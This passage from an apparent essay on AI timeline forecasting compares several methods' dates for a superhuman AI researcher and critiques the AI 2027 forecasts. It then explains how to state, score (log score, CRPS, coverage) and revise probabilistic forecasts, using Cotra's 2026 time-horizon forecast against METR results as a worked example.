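They then estimated when a *superhuman AI researcher* would arrive, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The table lists their methods by date.

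| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
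| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of AI's help, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

Where a row has two dates, they come from different assumptions. The fourth and last rows leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. The last row's date could also be too early, because people may overestimate how much AI helps them. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep AI progress accelerating.

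The forecasters got the earliest date by discarding the runs of their existing model that did not match METR's result and looking at when the milestone arrived in the rest. Filtering like this is a legitimate way to update a simulation, but it relies on the part of the model that its makers had taken least seriously. If 4% of 10,000 runs match, 400 remain, and all of them combine inputs that looked extreme in August. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. At least two observations are needed to estimate how steeply the curve is rising, since one gives only its current height.

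A 4% event can also mean that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster had 80% confidence in the model, and the only alternative gave the November result a 30% chance. The probability that the model is right and the result occurs is 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, and the corresponding probability for the alternative is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Confidence in the model should therefore fall to 0.032/0.092, or 35%, and the filtered February date then deserves less weight than the cruder extrapolations. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They ultimately predicted that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

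Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they draw on overlapping evidence, much of it from one company. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is too high, or Anthropic is unusual, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

### What the estimate leaves open

Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. He considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. That acceleration requires better AI to supply more research labour, the extra labour to produce more research, and the research to produce better AI. METR's result is most informative about the first step. On the second, it rules out only the extreme case in which extra labour is almost useless without faster growth in computing. A limit on progress at several times today's pace would not have shown up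 yet.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes the doubts further. Tadepalli had endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later became less comfortable with them. METR excluded growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli thinks it likely that growth in the computing power used for experiments drove part of the acceleration. If so, AI's share is smaller than 80%, and the speed-up will last only as long as the experiment budget keeps growing. Tadepalli also points out that an AI better than people at AI research may still lack the data to master other fields, which METR's report does not address.

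The forecast dates have moved both earlier and later, as follows. The milestones are not identical, so readers can compare only the direction and rough size of each change.

| Revision | Milestone | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections during 2025 | Superhuman coder (Lifland's horizon model) | August 2027 to November 2029 | Code and model structure |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster doubling, lower milestone level |
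| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | New measures |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | 50% before 2029 to probably 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

The largest change on record, 27 months, came from repairing the model rather than from developments in AI. The original forecast's error bars could not reflect that uncertainty, because every run of the simulation contained the same mistake. This supports titotal's view that the structure needed more scrutiny than the inputs. It doesn't show that the structure generally erred towards early dates, because the rebuilt model, which gave later dates, underestimated the acceleration in November.

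The arrival date won't settle the dispute over whether each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, either. If a superhuman coder appears in September 2027, when the accelerating curve reaches Jurkovic's level, the doublings may have shortened as predicted. But it could equally be that research sped up in late 2025 for reasons the curve doesn't include, or that the milestone required a shorter horizon than anyone supposed. If none has appeared by 2030, the horizon may still have followed the curve, with real programming work requiring something more than a long horizon.

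Anthropic's index should be informative sooner. If it rises by about 15 points between October 2026 and October 2027, last year's gain was probably a one-time jump. A rise of about 29 points would suggest a new steady pace. If the acceleration instead compounds, the index should rise by far more than 29 points. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

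## Stating the forecast, scoring it and revising it

Part of the argument over AI 2027 was about what it predicted. Forecasters can avoid most such disputes by writing out the full forecast before anyone knows the result.

### What a complete statement contains

Take an invented example. Companies want to sell storage in synthetic DNA as an ordinary archive for data. The price of writing data has halved every year for ten years, and it probably has to fall another thousandfold, give or take a factor of ten. That is about ten halvings. A forecaster who gives half the weight to a steady trend, a quarter each to an accelerating and a slowing one, and 5% to the milestone being unreachable could write:

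> The milestone is the day some company first stores at least a terabyte of data in DNA for each of ten unrelated paying customers. Audited accounts or a statement from the customers will settle whether that has happened. The forecast uses data up to 30 November 2026 and assumes that no government restricts DNA synthesis. The 10th percentile is early 2032, the median is the second half of 2036 and the 90th percentile is 2053. The chance of arrival is 37% by the end of 2034, 52% by the end of 2036, 76% by the end of 2041 and 86% by the end of 2046. The chance that it never arrives is 5%.

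The cut-off date matters because models change. AI 2027 published a revised model on 8 June 2025, after titotal had written most of a critique of the old one. The rule for judging whether a milestone has arrived also has to cover publication delays. When Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* used METR's page of time horizons on 6 October, the page listed no update since 8 May. A forecast of the longest *reported* horizon could therefore have been wrong in September only because METR had published nothing new.

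A forecast should give the probability of its assumptions, or readers will forget that it depends on them. When Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose the chance of arrival that year is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and a slowdown has a 25% chance. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 48%, so including the possibility of a slowdown makes arrival that year slightly less likely than not.

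### Mode, median and mean

Waiting times usually have a long late tail. The mode (the most likely date) then comes first, the median later and the mean last. AI 2027's horizon model shows how far apart they can be. It drew the first doubling time from a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. If *m* is the median and *s* the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then

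**mode = *m* × e^(−*s*²) and mean = *m* × e^(*s*²/2)**

The range implies a median doubling time of 4.7 months and an *s* of 0.5, which gives a mode of 3.7 months and a mean of 5.4. The lower of the two milestone levels was ten doublings away. On a plain exponential starting in April 2025, the most likely crossing date is May 2028, the median is March 2029 and the mean is October 2029. The 17-month gap between the earliest and latest of these dates comes entirely from uncertainty about the doubling time.

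As titotal noted, the median of the sum of two lognormal quantities is higher than the sum of their medians. For example, if two independent steps each have a median of five years and an *s* of 0.5, their total has a median of about 10.6 years. A forecaster who adds up median estimates for a series of steps will therefore get too early a date.

The mean arrival time is useless if the forecast gives any probability to the milestone never arriving. Even a 5% chance of "never" makes the mean infinite, however soon the milestone arrives in the other 95% of cases. Simulation software will still print a mean, but it averages only the runs in which the milestone arrived, so the result depends on how long the programmer let the simulation run. The median is finite as long as the milestone has a better than even chance of ever arriving. If the probability of "never" is 10% or more, the 90th percentile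 doesn't exist, and the forecaster should say so instead of quoting the 90th percentile of the runs in which the milestone arrived.

### How readers took AI 2027's date

AI 2027 is written as a story, so it had to place its events in particular months, and it put superintelligence in 2027. According to titotal, 2027 was not any author's median forecast. The authors argued that it was plausible.

The qualification reached fewer people than the story did. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, 166,000 watched an interview with the authors, and a video about the scenario drew millions of views. The authors had also presented the work as a forecast, with five research appendices and simulation code. Readers who checked the horizon model would have found 2027 there too, since Lifland's original median in it for a superhuman coder was August 2027. That date came from one model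 and was for an earlier milestone, but few readers could be expected to distinguish it from the scenario's date.

Naam still treated the scenario as a forecast in November 2026, listing it among influential forecasts and comparing its time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Such a comparison can show that the scenario's path was wrong, but not how good the authors' probabilities were, because the authors had not offered that path as their median. Critics can still fairly test the numbers that the authors made famous.

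By then the authors had substantially revised their forecast and expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A reader who had assumed that 2027 was their forecast all along would have seen no change. One line beside the title giving the authors' medians would have made the revision clear.

### When a bound is the better statement

A lower bound is useful when the data rule out early dates but not late ones. A short, noisy record can support "at least 14 years" even when any central date would be little more than a guess. A bound also suits a model with a known bias. Sevilla and Riedel's model was optimistic, so it was safer to use it to say that a quantum computer had less than a 5% chance of breaking RSA-2048 before 2039 than to give a median date. A bound still protects only against the errors that the forecaster has thought of.

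The decision may also depend on one tail of the forecast distribution. An organisation that takes eight years to replace its encryption needs to know when the risk of a code-breaking machine will first exceed what it can tolerate, and the median arrival date is of little use for that.

A bound should always be stated with its probability, because people soon shorten "less than 5% before 2039" to "not before 2039". It should also be tight enough that it could turn out to be wrong, whereas "less than 50% before 2028" is compatible with almost any view of the technology.

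Measurements, too, are sometimes better stated as bounds. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured on its older tasks, so "probably more than 16 hours" describes a strong model's horizon better than a precise figure.

### The model's output and the forecaster's judgement

AI 2027 reports the results of two models and an "all things considered" forecast, which adjusted for geopolitics and the economy. titotal declined to discuss the adjusted forecast because AI 2027 gave no further information about it. Readers usually can't check an overall judgement like this, and when it fails, they can't tell whether the model or the adjustment was wrong.

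Every model omits something, so forecasters still need to use judgement. They should publish the model's distribution unchanged, then the distribution adjusted by judgement, with the size of each adjustment and the reason for it. Cotra did a simpler version of this when forecasting what METR's time horizon would be at the end of 2026, giving both the trend's figure of somewhat less than 20 hours and an adjusted median of 24 hours. Anyone can later score both numbers and see whether the adjustment helped.

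Forecasters can easily count the same effect twice at this stage. For example, if the fitted trend already includes years with recessions, adding a year for the risk of a recession makes the forecast too late.

### Three ways to score a forecast

The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. If a forecaster's 80% ranges are well calibrated, about eight outcomes in ten should fall inside them, and five or fewer would do so only about 3% of the time. A result that low is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence, provided the ten forecasts don't all depend on the same trend. The result of a single forecast is almost no evidence either way. Coverage also doesn't measure precision, so a range from next year to the year 3000 will nearly always count as a success.

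The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and lower scores are worse. The rule is *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely can expect a score of −0.67 if they report 60%, but −0.98 if they report 90%. Nguyen and Fithian used proper scoring rules to compare methods of estimating time horizons on results held out from each method's fit, and their estimates scored better than the standard ones.

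The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, takes account of near misses. If *F*(*t*) is the forecast probability of arrival by date *t*, and *A*(*t*) is 0 before the arrival and 1 from then on, then

**CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *A*(*t*))² d*t***

The result is in years, and lower is better. For a forecast of a single date with no uncertainty, it equals the number of years by which the date was wrong.

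Suppose two forecasters give these chances for a milestone.

| Arrival | Confident forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| In 2027 | 10% | 15% |
| In 2028 | 60% | 25% |
| In 2029 | 20% | 25% |
| In 2030 | 5% | 15% |
| Later or never | 5% | 20% |

If the milestone arrives in 2030, the confident forecaster's logarithmic score is ln 0.05, or −3.00, and the cautious one's is ln 0.15, or −1.90. A simple version of the CRPS adds up the squared differences between the cumulative probability and the outcome at the end of each year, where the outcome is 0 if the milestone has not yet arrived and 1 if it has. The confident forecaster gave cumulative probabilities of 10%, 70%, 90% and 95% for the first four year-ends, and the outcomes were 0, 0, 0 and 1. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.49, 0.81 and 0.0025, which add up to 1.31.

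| What happened | Log score, confident | Log score, cautious | CRPS, confident | CRPS, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived in 2028 | −0.51 | −1.39 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Arrived in 2030 | −3.00 | −1.90 | 1.31 | 0.65 |
| Had not arrived by the end of 2028 | −1.20 | −0.51 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The last row shows how to score a forecast when the milestone has not arrived yet. The logarithmic score uses the probability each forecaster gave to no arrival by today, which was 30% for one and 60% for the other. The CRPS is calculated only up to today's date. Dropping unresolved forecasts would leave only the early arrivals in the sample, which would favor forecasters who predicted early dates.

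Interim scores have the opposite bias, because a forecast of "never" gets the best possible score until the milestone arrives. The CRPS also needs a fixed end date if the forecast gives "never" any probability. With 10% on "never", *F* levels off at 90%, and after an arrival the score keeps growing by 0.01 a year.

For a distant milestone it is better to forecast the measure as well as the date, because the measure gives a result every year.

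### Scoring Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile 15 hours and the 80th percentile 40 hours. On a logarithmic scale, the median is almost midway between the other two, so a bell curve slightly wider on its upper side fits all three. That curve gives a percentile for any result, but it is poorly constrained at the extremes because it is based on only three points.

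| Result | Time horizon | Percentile of the January forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, bottom of its interval | 5.3 hours | below the 1st |
| Opus 4.6, central estimate | 12 hours | 11th |
| Opus 4.6, top of its interval | 66 hours | 95th |
| Working week reported in November | about 40 hours | 80th |
| The same, if human times are off by a factor of 2.3 | 17 or 92 hours | 28th or 99th |
| Cotra's revised guess in March | over 100 hours | 99th or higher |

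The Opus 4.6 result arrived within weeks of the forecast, and by March Cotra had called the forecast much too conservative. The measurement alone could not support such a firm conclusion, because its interval covers nearly every outcome the forecast allowed for. Treating 12 hours as the minimum for the year's final result rules out only the lowest 11% of the forecast and raises the median from 24 hours to 26.

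The stronger argument concerned growth over the remaining ten months. If Opus 4.6 really had a 12-hour horizon in February, the horizon would grow to 39 hours by the end of December at the long-run doubling time of 196 days, or to 69 hours at a doubling time of 131 days. To exceed 100 hours, it would have to double about every 108 days. The revised guess therefore depended on both the 12-hour estimate being right and growth continuing at roughly the fastest rate METR had measured.

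Cotra also pointed out that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and that AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The 14 tasks are already part of the data behind the 12-hour estimate, so they shouldn't count again. The browser and the compiler are separate evidence, but Cotra noted that such projects are much more precisely specified than METR's tasks.

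In November, Faisal reported a horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra, and the latest doubling time is 3.6 months. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the result is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. Well-calibrated forecasters see a result that high or higher one time in five, so the forecast was low but not badly so. Six more weeks at the same pace would bring the horizon to about 52 hours at the end of December, half of what Cotra guessed in March.

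Adjusting the trend upward seems to have helped, but only a little. A final figure of 40 hours would be about 1.35 times as likely under Cotra's forecast as under a forecast with the same spread but a median of 20 hours.

These scores are provisional, and METR could still publish a higher figure before the year ends, but measurement is the larger problem. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone often shifts a horizon by a factor of two either way, and the set then in use had no task longer than 30 hours. Cotra's 80th percentile was beyond the longest task, and Cotra expected METR to need new tasks. The new set relies mostly on estimated human times, so the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for a systematic error matters here too. In true expert hours, the January forecast might have been slightly too high or far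 too low.

When the leading model scored 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Cotra also forecast a median top score of 169 for the end of 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has since reached 166. That is three points below the median, whereas progress on the time horizon was above the median. Cotra gave no other percentiles for the index, so the forecast provides no standard for judging whether that miss is large.

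### What one new point should change

A new value can change the estimated level, the slope and the choice of curve, in that order of size.

When a measure has little measurement error, the forecast should start from the new value. Suppose a technology has averaged one doubling a year for ten years and needs ten more to reach the milestone. If it doubles twice in the next year, eight doublings remain instead of the expected nine, which makes the forecast date a year earlier. The slope changes much less, rising to 1.09 doublings a year when averaged over all eleven years, and this makes the date another eight months earlier.

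If a new measurement is noisy, the estimated level should move only part of the way toward it. The fraction to move is the variance of the old prediction divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the new measurement. According to Metavert, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4. Doubling every 131 days, the horizon would be 7.3 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The intervals imply standard errors of about 0.5 doublings for the prediction and 0.93 for the new measurement. The fraction is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.86), or about 22%, so the estimate should rise from 7.3 hours to 8.2, not to the measured 12. At the same growth rate, 8.2 hours becomes 38 by 20 November, and 12 hours becomes 55. The reported working week is closer to 38 hours, but one rough figure isn't enough to show that the method works.

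The weights on different curves should change least. Suppose that for the coming year an accelerating curve implies 1.1 doublings, an exponential 1.0 and a slowing curve 0.9, and that yearly noise has a standard deviation of half a doubling. If there are actually two doublings, the result is two standard deviations above what the exponential implied. Even so, the weights move only from 25%, 50% and 25% to about 35%, 49% and 16%, so switching entirely to the accelerating curve would be an overreaction.

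### Telling a break from noise

If the noise in yearly growth is half a doubling, a rise from one doubling a year to two is two standard errors above the old rate after one year. A rise from one to one and a half takes four years to reach the same threshold. Until then, the forecaster has to rely on other evidence, such as a known cause or a second measure that changed at the same time.

The points that follow an outlier are the best guide to its cause. If it was a measurement error, the next value returns to the old line. If the technology jumped once, later values run parallel to the old line but above it. If the growth rate changed, later values keep moving further from it.

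The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried these readings on METR's chart of Anthropic's capabilities index. In dprkay's version, the index jumped when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then rose at 1.63 times the old slope. This matched the points quite well, and METR's analysis had ruled out only a jump with no change of slope. For the coming year, dprkay's version implies a rise of about 24 points, against METR's 29. But dprkay had several chances to find a pattern in a handful of points, having also redrawn the chart with public models only and with the Opus models only, and left the smaller Sonnet models out of the final fit.

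Forecasters who say in advance what a break in the trend would look like can't decide afterwards what counts as one. ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than before, without the large jump.

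The forecast date also moves later as time passes without the milestone being reached. If 2036 ends without a commercial DNA archive and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the median in the invented forecast moves from 2036 to the end of 2041, and the chance of "never" doubles to about 10%. This shift is not a sign that the forecast was bad. When publishing the new date, the forecaster should say how much of the change comes from the passing of time, how much from new data, and how much from changes to the model or the milestone.
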